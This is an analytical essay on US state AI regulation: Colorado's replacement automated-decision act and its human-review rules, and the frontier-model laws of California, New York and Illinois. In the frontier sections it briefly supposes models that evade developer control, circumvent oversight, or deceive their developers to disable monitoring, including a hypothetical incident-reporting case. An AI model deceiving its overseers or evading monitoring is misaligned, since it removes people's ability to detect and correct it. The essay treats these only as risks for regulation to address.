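Companies spent two years trying to narrow Colorado's act. BSA (2024), a trade group for software makers, submitted a marked-up copy that would have tied the definition of a high-risk system to the purpose its maker intended. A bill to amend the act failed in May 2025. That August, in a special session called mainly over the budget, legislators again failed to agree on how to change the act and only postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

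xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court in April 2026. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by pressing developers to make their models' output fit the state's views on discrimination. The Justice Department, which an executive order of December 2025 had told to challenge state AI laws, intervened on xAI's side later that month. Its complaint was about equal protection. The act made companies guard against unequal effects on protected groups but exempted systems that a company used to increase diversity. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcing the act while the case was paused.

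The lawsuit probably did not cause the repeal. Polis had wanted changes since he signed the act, and a working group he had convened published the outline of a replacement in March, before xAI sued. The legislature passed SB 26-189 on May 9. Polis signed it on May 14, and it "repeals and reenacts" the older provisions (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, 2026). But the suit made another failure to agree riskier, and the replacement keeps little of what xAI and the Justice Department attacked.

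The 2024 act exempted general chatbots only if their usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, which invited an argument about free speech. The 2026 act exempts a chatbot if its usage policy bans using the output in a consequential decision and nobody markets or configures the chatbot for that use. A developer can meet those conditions without changing what the model writes.

Mills reported in October 2026 that the suit was ongoing and enforcement remained suspended. The state has nevertheless kept the replacement's effective date of January 1, 2027.

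### "Materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision. An output does so if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by otherwise meaningfully changing how the decision is made. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

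The second part is narrower than the 2024 wording, which required only that the output *could* have changed the result. Suppose a rental applicant scores 40 out of 100, but the agent would have refused her whatever the score because the file shows that she stopped paying rent at her last three apartments. The score was still a substantial factor under the 2024 act, but under the 2026 act the landlord can argue that it did not change the result.

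The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is still much lower than California's. The complaint is correct, so a company that is exempt from California's rules because it has a careful reviewer may still be covered by Colorado's.

Some of the exemptions could matter more than the threshold. The act excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise, organise or route information, and systems that present information without producing a score, ranking, prediction or other inference that influences the decision. So a vendor might replace the score with three "highlights" from each application. If the program highlighted a gap in employment for one applicant and a promotion for another, it would influence the agent about as much as a score would. The attorney general could reasonably argue that choosing which facts to show is an "other inference", but the wording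 leaves room for dispute.

The new act treats some industries separately. Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 law on discriminatory models count as complying with the new act in their insurance business. Hospitals, health plans and others bound by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers.

### A reviewer who does not default to the output

A company that uses covered ADMT must tell people beforehand, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it, and to explain the person's rights and how to learn more. They can then ask the company to correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and to provide "meaningful human review".

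The act defines that term, which the 2024 act never did. The company designates the reviewer, who must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the application itself;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

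Critics of California's rule worried about whether a person who merely agrees with the software has reviewed anything, and this wording is the most direct answer in any of the general laws covered so far. But compliance is hard to prove, because "does not default" describes how somebody thinks. A reviewer who upholds 98 of 100 rejections may be deferring to the program, or the program may be good. Section 5's experiments with doctors make it hard to dismiss the possibility of deference.

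Only indirect evidence could separate the two. An investigator could plant a few files with obvious errors, or compare how often different reviewers overturn the same kind of decision. The act does not require companies to do either, but it does require them to keep records for three years that are "reasonably necessary" to show compliance.

The company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In 2026 Colorado's legislators expanded what the review must include, but they also gave companies more room to refuse it by making the duty depend on cost instead of feasibility.

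### The attorney general's rules

The legislature left much of this to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and allowed him to use presumptions to clarify "materially influence". In August 2026 his office published a first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which sets detailed requirements for the human review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and software may not assist with the review. The company must answer within 45 days, with reasons specific to the person's evidence, and keep a record of who reviewed the case, what they could see, what they decided and when.

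The draft also listed seven factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it can be undone, the cost of the review and the company's size. The company had to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable.

One of the draft's examples concerns a tenant whose lease a management company declines to renew because software counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Running the program again wouldn't help, because it would still lack that information, so a person has to consider her evidence. In another, a program rejects a shopper's application for a store credit card at the till. The reviewer only has to check that the program worked as intended and that the shopper's credit score was below the store's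 threshold. The draft thus let a reviewer check the program instead of reconsidering the person's case, at least when the stakes were low.

The August draft did not settle the trigger. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) noted that regulators were asking the public to choose between two competing tests. According to the law firm Seyfarth, both included a presumption that companies could rebut. An interim draft on October 6 chose one of the tests, which presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". A company could rebut the presumption with evidence such as a decision-maker's independent review of substantial information, or a fixed cut-off applied to everyone.

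Business groups disliked the presumption. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who reached the same answer as an accurate program for her own reasons. That is true, but it is less convincing as an objection because only the company knows what its reviewer looked at. New York City left that knowledge with employers, and section 7 describes the results.

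Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. By Staney's account, the presumption now applies once a program has produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company has reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut it, an employer needs evidence about the person who decided, such as what else she looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. The 72 seconds per file in section 1 would be weak evidence for an employer.

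A company can therefore use human review to avoid Colorado's law, but only if it can document the review. The rule also leaves the same gap seen in California and New York City, because a company that privately concludes it can rebut the presumption will send no notices.

### One recruiter under four laws

Suppose a furniture company wants five customer-service agents and gets 1,000 applications. Its software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 files properly, hires five people and rejects the other 45. Nobody opens the remaining 950. The company does this in New York City, Los Angeles and Denver, with similar applicants each time.

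| Law | The 950 nobody read | The 45 she read and rejected | Can a rejected applicant get a human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Covered | No |
| California's privacy regulations | Covered | Probably not covered | Perhaps not, because of a hiring exception |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Yes, if technically feasible |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Covered | Presumed covered, unless the company rebuts it | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

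All four laws cover the 950, even though they define the software's role quite differently. The New York and California laws apply for the same reason they applied to the Fresno recruiter in section 6, because the ranking alone eliminated the people whose files nobody opened. In Colorado, the ranking was a substantial factor under the old act, and the new act mentions "ranking" by name.

The laws differ more over the 45 applicants. California's rules do not apply if the recruiter passes the three tests in section 6. She may give the ranking little weight at this stage, but the same tool has already screened everybody, so New York's audit and notice requirements cover these applicants too. Colorado's 2024 act would have given all 45 the reasons and an appeal, since the ranking could have affected them however carefully she read their files. Under the 2026 act, the company can try to show that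 the ranking made no difference once she had opened the file, and her notes from the day would help a great deal.

A rejected applicant's options vary even among the laws that cover her. California normally requires a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. But as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the requirement doesn't apply when a business uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The furniture company will probably say its ranking meets these conditions. If it does, the 950 in Los Angeles would get a notice and could ask how the program had ranked them, but nobody would have to read their applications.

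In Denver they could ask for a review. If 5% of the 950 did, about 48 people, and each file took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 16 hours and cost $480 at $30 an hour, so cost is a weak reason not to offer them.

The company could make a better argument, that a review isn't worth doing if it can't lead to a job. The August draft gave it 45 days to answer, and a company that hires within three weeks will have filled all five jobs by then. The draft told companies to put an adverse outcome on hold during the review "where possible", but an employer is unlikely to keep a call centre short of staff for six weeks because the applicant ranked 640th has asked for a review. The employer could also point to the seven factors, one of which is whether the harm can be undone.

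Rankings are also hard to review. The recruiter may find application number 640 good, but whether the software was wrong depends on how it compares with the 50 files she read, or with the 639 ranked above it. The draft forbade using software for that comparison. A conscientious reviewer could check each appeal against the 50 files, which would take her another day or two in total for all 48 appeals. The draft's example of an employer choosing 10 interviewees from 87 applicants covers only which notice the other 77 should get.

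Suppose the company wants to avoid these duties without changing its software, so it has the recruiter open all 950 remaining files for 72 seconds each. That takes 19 hours and costs $570. In California this might work, if she actually looks at each application along with the rank. In New York it would not help by itself, but the company could instead change the ranking's weight at no cost, like section 7's hotel group. Neither change would have helped under Colorado's 2024 act. Under the 2026 act, the company would have to persuade the attorney general that 72 seconds was enough for the recruiter's own judgement to displace the ranking, which it would presumably want to avoid.

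### What Colorado gave up

The replacement has a lot in its favor. Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 act, was also the lead Senate sponsor of its successor, which had sponsors from both parties. A narrower law that companies might follow is better than a broad one that legislators kept postponing. The replacement also gives individuals information they can use. Under the August draft, a rejected applicant could obtain her score and the names of the sources behind her data. The Chamber wanted to limit disclosure to categories, arguing that people could use scores to work out how a company's model operates.

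The act is also easier to comply with alongside other laws. A lender that sends the notices federal credit law already requires can add a few lines to them instead of sending separate ones, and the August draft let employers do the same with notices about background reports. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) had asked the state to make its rules work with existing privacy frameworks in this way. Similar wording in other states would make their rules more alike without a model law, because they would all build on the same federal notice.

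The 2026 act drops the original act's requirement that companies look for patterns of discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among its omissions. The applicant ranked 640th can learn her score, correct her employment dates and perhaps get a second reading. But no one at the furniture company has to check whether women end up in the bottom half more often than men, and she cannot find that out from her own file. She could still sue under Colorado's discrimination law, and the 2026 act helps her a little by dividing fault between the employer and the vendor and voiding contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. But she would first have to suspect discrimination, a weakness that the original act tried to fix.

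The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on October 26. Business groups at the same hearing asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their request for more time was reasonable, since the final rules came out six weeks before they take effect. The attorney general's office had offered only an assurance that it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

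Colorado's and California's new rules both start on January 1, 2027. Both now regulate "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and "uses computation", and both call for a reviewer who understands the output and can overrule it. Zweifel-Keegan nonetheless calls their thresholds "vastly different". Colorado's act also covers nonprofits and small firms below California's size limits.

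Enforcement will probably matter more than any of these differences. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 40% of one additional employee's time. From January 2028, he must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given a chance to fix a violation.

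## Frontier AI: how three states came to similar laws

Laws on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train, spread from California to New York and then to Illinois between September 2025 and July 2026. Their central definitions match almost word for word, although no national body drafted them. These laws are much narrower than Colorado's 2024 AI act, which no other state copied.

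### Who has to comply

Most laws in earlier sections cover companies that use software in decisions about people, depending on how much the software contributes to the decision. The frontier laws instead cover companies that develop AI models, and whether a company is covered depends on its size and the size of its model.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That many operations would take 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 58 days. The total includes later training, so a model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to refine exceeds the threshold.

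The laws impose heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a shorter report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws refer only to large developers.

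Adding a human reviewer doesn't change any of this. The landlord in Section 1 could have a person read every application or none, and nothing would change for the company that built the model behind the scoring program.

The laws also leave safety standards to the companies. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework.

### Human oversight in the definition of harm

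In these laws, human oversight mainly helps define the harm that a framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime. The cyberattack or crime counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

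The same phrase appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the three laws defines it.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a payment network and causes $2 billion in damage. If he gave the agent a target and left it to run, it acted without meaningful supervision, and the definition covers the attack. If he read and approved every command, the definition probably doesn't cover it, although the damage is the same. The agent also didn't evade his control, since it did what he wanted. It is harder to say whether the definition covers the attack if he approved 400 commands in a few minutes, much as Cigna's doctors approved denials. The Cigna ruling gives little guidance because it concerned insurance plans and a different statute.

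Developers have less reason to exploit this gap than the companies in earlier sections, because the phrase affects which dangers their frameworks must cover and which incidents they must report, not whether the law applies to them. A developer could in theory leave closely supervised attacks out of its framework, but it would gain little, since a test of a model's hacking skills measures much the same thing whether or not a person approves each step.

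SB 53's failed predecessor, SB 1047, used broader wording, referring to a model acting with "limited" oversight. A lightly supervised attack would have met that description but might not meet SB 53's.

Earlier laws dealt with the risk that reviewers would do their job badly, and these laws also deal with the risk that a model will defeat oversight. A framework must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the company uses it internally. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

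### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required much more than disclosure. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model helped to create. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance every year from January 2026. The bill would also have put duties on companies that supplied the computing power.

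Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law focused on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, was built around such decisions.

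Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might well need its own approach if Congress did nothing. He convened a working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations.

SB 53 kept the fault that Newsom had stressed most. It retained the computing threshold and added the revenue test, so the law does not cover a small, specialised model, however dangerous it is. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. Newsom signed it anyway, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The main change was to developers' obligations, which suggests that SB 1047 failed more because of the burden it imposed than because of its threshold.

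### What SB 53 lost on the way

Legislators weakened SB 53 before Newsom signed it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and deleted yearly independent audits. The committee had added the audits earlier in the session, with a start date of 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

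Legislators also narrowed the list of incidents that a developer must report. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. SB 1047 treated the theft of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 does so only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's model weights in January, and an attack using them injured people in November, SB 1047 would have required a report in January, when the state might still have been able to prepare. SB 53 doesn't require a report until someone is hurt, though other laws might require one sooner. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

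### New York's governor crosses out a bill

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, wanted a stronger law than California's. According to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have applied to those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue. To reach developers such as China's DeepSeek, it also covered companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

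In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's, almost unchanged. Legislators considered this a take-it-or-leave-it offer, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC argued that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard". Hochul explained in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

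Money may also have played a part. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the fund had scared Hochul, but that is thin evidence. Her spokesperson said donations do not affect her decisions, and Bores had himself held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign.

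Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York legislators won some departures from California's text, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

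New York also shortened the time for reporting incidents. Suppose a company's engineers find strong evidence on March 1 that a model has deceived them to disable monitoring, in a way that meets the definition, and confirm it on March 11. New York requires a report within 72 hours after the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief, which would be March 4. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If that means the day of confirmation, the California report is due on March 26, about three weeks after New York's. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

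The largest difference from California's law may be the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it every two years, disclose their main owners and share the cost of running it. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York's law could diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases, the spending test and the provision on smaller models trained from larger ones. The final act also omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

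Lapowsky points out that a second copy of SB 53 is largely redundant. A privacy law helps only the residents of the state that passes it, but SB 53 regulates the company, and a framework on a public website is as useful in New York as in California. One source saw little difference between the governor's version and a veto. That criticism is too harsh for New York's final law, though it was fair for her first proposal, whose main effect would have been to let a second attorney general sue.

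For the same reason, a copied law adds little work for companies. A business with a careful framework for California has already done most of what New York requires, whereas a third privacy law usually requires a third set of notices.

### Illinois puts the audits back

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The law combines parts of the earlier California and New York laws. Its framework clause uses California's weaker verb, "approaches", and its whistleblower section closely follows California's. Its 72-hour deadline, higher fine for repeat violations and registration requirement match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing one template.

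Illinois also passed an audit requirement, which the other two legislatures had tried and failed to do. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

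The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including whether it followed its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. A company that promises to test for biological weapons every month but does so every quarter has not followed its framework. It would pass easily if it had promised only to "consider appropriate testing."

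Illinois's audits still have advantages over New York City's audits of hiring software. Outsiders can't tell which employers the city's law covers, but Illinois will publish a list of registered developers, and there are few enough that a missing name would stand out. Illinois's auditors must also describe any material departures from the act's requirements, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, whereas the city's law sets no penalty for a bad result.

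SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full audit report on request, while the Illinois act gives the state access to a redacted version. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and these redactions could cover much of what a regulator would want to read.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
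|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | How the company "approaches" risks | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
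| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
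| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted from the states

Nine days after Pritzker signed, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), praised all three laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism". States pass laws that mirror one another, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress then finds it easier to write a federal law. He says state laws should share a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that adding other requirements could lead to "policy creep", and he wants to leave highly technical reviews and national security risks to the federal government.

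Audits are an odd item on that list of three elements, because OpenAI praised the California and New York laws, which don't require them. The list more likely describes whatever the most recent state had managed to pass than what is essential. This gives states more room to add requirements than the phrase "policy creep" suggests, because a provision that looks like an unwelcome extra this year may become part of the template once a large state enacts it.

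OpenAI also took its position late in New York. Leading the Future, the fund that Brockman helped finance, had attacked the RAISE Act as part of a "patchwork" of state laws. Brockman's funding does not establish OpenAI's own position, but the company's later praise was for the version that Hochul had rewritten.

Anthropic took a side earlier. In September 2025 the California committee listed it among SB 53's supporters, the only frontier developer it named there. Several trade associations opposed the bill, some of them unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic had also published its own proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, as a basis for state, federal or international law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ranks that proposal among the two lightest of the nine frameworks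 it compares. Unlike SB 53, the proposal did not require developers to secure models against theft or tampering. Anthropic therefore supported a bill that required more of it than its own draft did, though by then legislators had removed the audits and the $10 million penalty.

The two strategies lead to different advice for a fourth state. On Lehane's view, that state should copy the existing text and not add to it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 helped create the text that others copied, but it does not obviously imply opposition to a stricter one.

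Both companies had self-interested reasons to accept disclosure. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little more of them and held their rivals to the same practice.

### What converged

CSIS finds that governments have converged on regulating frontier models through safety frameworks, publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk, but have diverged on which companies, models and harms a law should cover.

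The pattern CSIS reports fits the nine frameworks well, but they include the European Union's rules and bills that no state has passed. The EU applies its strictest duties to models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and can add smaller models individually. Its list of harms includes violations of fundamental rights. The three state laws now on the books have the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but differ on audits, deadlines, whistleblowers and the supervising office. They agree on what to regulate and differ somewhat on how, which is nearly the reverse of the CSIS pattern.

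CSIS also gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the statute says 72 hours. California is therefore the exception among the three.

CSIS attributes the convergence to the small circle of people involved. The same few companies commented on every proposal, and some of the same experts worked on several. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group drafting the EU's code of practice. State legislators also coordinated with one another. These connections explain why the proposals were similar from the start. The explanation for New York is simpler, because the governor's office replaced the legislature's text with California's.

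CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" and that bills in other states quickly became more like it. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, follows it closely, with the same revenue threshold and no compulsory audit. Massachusetts had not enacted it when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. Michigan's H.B. 4668 differs more from SB 53. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model's computing power and more than $100 million on all its models over 12 months, and it would require outside audits. But it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS describes it as far from final approval and expects that it may lose its more controversial parts before any final approval.

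The shared definitions could also diverge. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. If California raised the threshold to 10^27, New York and Illinois would stay at 10^26 until they changed their own laws.

### Did copying raise or lower the standard?

Before SB 53, safety frameworks were voluntary, and ratings that CSIS cites suggest many were poor. In a 2025 rating by the Future of Life Institute, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group, SaferAI, gave the best company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. California can now fine a large developer that misleads the public about its framework or ignores it, and the other two states will be able to do so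 from 2027 or 2028.

The later laws also added more than they removed. New York added a shorter deadline and a dedicated office, and Illinois added audits. New York left out the whistleblower section, but California's still protects a safety employee in San Francisco. Bores said the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Because a company will probably publish one framework for every state, the detail New York requires should improve the document that Californians read, which is the California effect described in section 1.

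The enacted laws look weaker when compared with the bills that the California and New York legislatures first passed. Both bills would have forbidden the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no state has such a ban today. The New York bill's $30 million fine for a repeat violation would have been 6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The enacted $3 million fine is 0.6% of that company's revenue, and 0.015% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. SB 53 gave Hochul a respectable alternative to signing or vetoing the legislature's text. Without SB 53, she might have bargained from the stronger bill.

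She might also have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Governors had so far refused every version with a release ban, so it is hard to argue that copying deprived the public of one. Copying more plausibly did harm in the details, such as the reporting of stolen weights, where three states ended up with a weak definition from one state's late amendments.

As with the privacy template in section 6, later states strengthened a modest first version. So far, New York and Illinois have made it easier to find out whether a company is doing what it said it would, but neither has limited what a company may do.

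AI companies therefore still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited group of vetted organisations because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision. A developer that published a framework and followed it could honestly report that its new model carried a serious catastrophic risk and still release it without breaking any of the three laws. The release would break them only if the developer had promised in its framework not to release such a model, and it can change the framework by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

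## Frontier AI: limits of the state laws and the federal response

A developer can try to avoid the frontier laws by moving, staying under a threshold, or publishing a framework that commits it to very little, but it can't avoid them by hiring a reviewer. It can also hope that Congress or the courts will displace the laws altogether.

### Moving to Texas

California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains a model of the required size, without specifying where. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. If a San Francisco developer with several million California subscribers moved its head office to Austin and trained its next model in west Texas, California could still regulate it because of those subscribers, much as it regulates an Ohio retailer that sells to Californians. Training the model elsewhere would not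 avoid the size threshold either, because the threshold counts computing operations wherever they take place.

To avoid these state laws, a frontier AI developer would have to stop serving California, New York and Illinois, where about a fifth of Americans live. Uber could truck its self-driving cars to Arizona in 2016 because it gave up little more than a test site.

The developer could instead argue that the laws violate the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts also read the clause as a limit on the states when Congress has not acted. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so the cost fell mostly on farmers who could not vote there. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected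 the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. A state still may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, but California's frontier law hardly does that, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its benefits to California. They lost that argument too, by five votes to four, although five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she thought judges could not weigh animal welfare against money. A developer with good evidence of cost could therefore make this argument again.

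In the industry's version of the argument, one state's rule on training becomes every state's rule because a company trains a model once for the whole country. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. This would have been a serious argument against California's vetoed SB 1047, which put conditions on the training itself. It is weaker against the three enacted laws because they mostly require documents, and a developer can reuse a framework written for California in New York with small changes.

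The states' authority is least certain over a model that never leaves the company. If a Texas developer used a model only in its own Texas offices, California could argue that a catastrophe might cross the border, but it could not point to a sale. The developer would cite an older decision against an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The Court left that decision standing in the pork case and described the law as directly regulating transactions that had no connection with Illinois.

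### What the thresholds miss

The 10^26 threshold counts the computing operations used to train a model, and lawmakers use it as a stand-in for what the model can do. It becomes a less accurate stand-in as training gets more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many, two years later. A company could then build a model as dangerous as one the state laws cover today without being subject to those laws.

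Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. New York's legislators tried to cover it, but the governor's rewrite removed the provision. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold, although it performed close to the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download. If its next model exceeded the threshold, a state would have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure and would have trouble collecting a fine. A Californian company that downloaded the weights and refined them would not take on DeepSeek's duties, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the company itself used.

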